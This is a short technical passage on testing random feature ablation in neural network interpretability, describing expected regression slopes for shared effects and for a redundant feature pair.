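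Researchers can test random ablation on the shared effects and replaceable pairs. For the shared effect, a regression on the switches should recover slopes in the ratio 0.7 to 0.3 if the later layers respond roughly linearly. For the replaceable pair, if each feature is ablated with probability one half, the regression should select both switches and give each about half of the full effect. Ablating one feature of the pair alone should then change nothing, and the researcher should record the difference between this result and the change the slope predicted.
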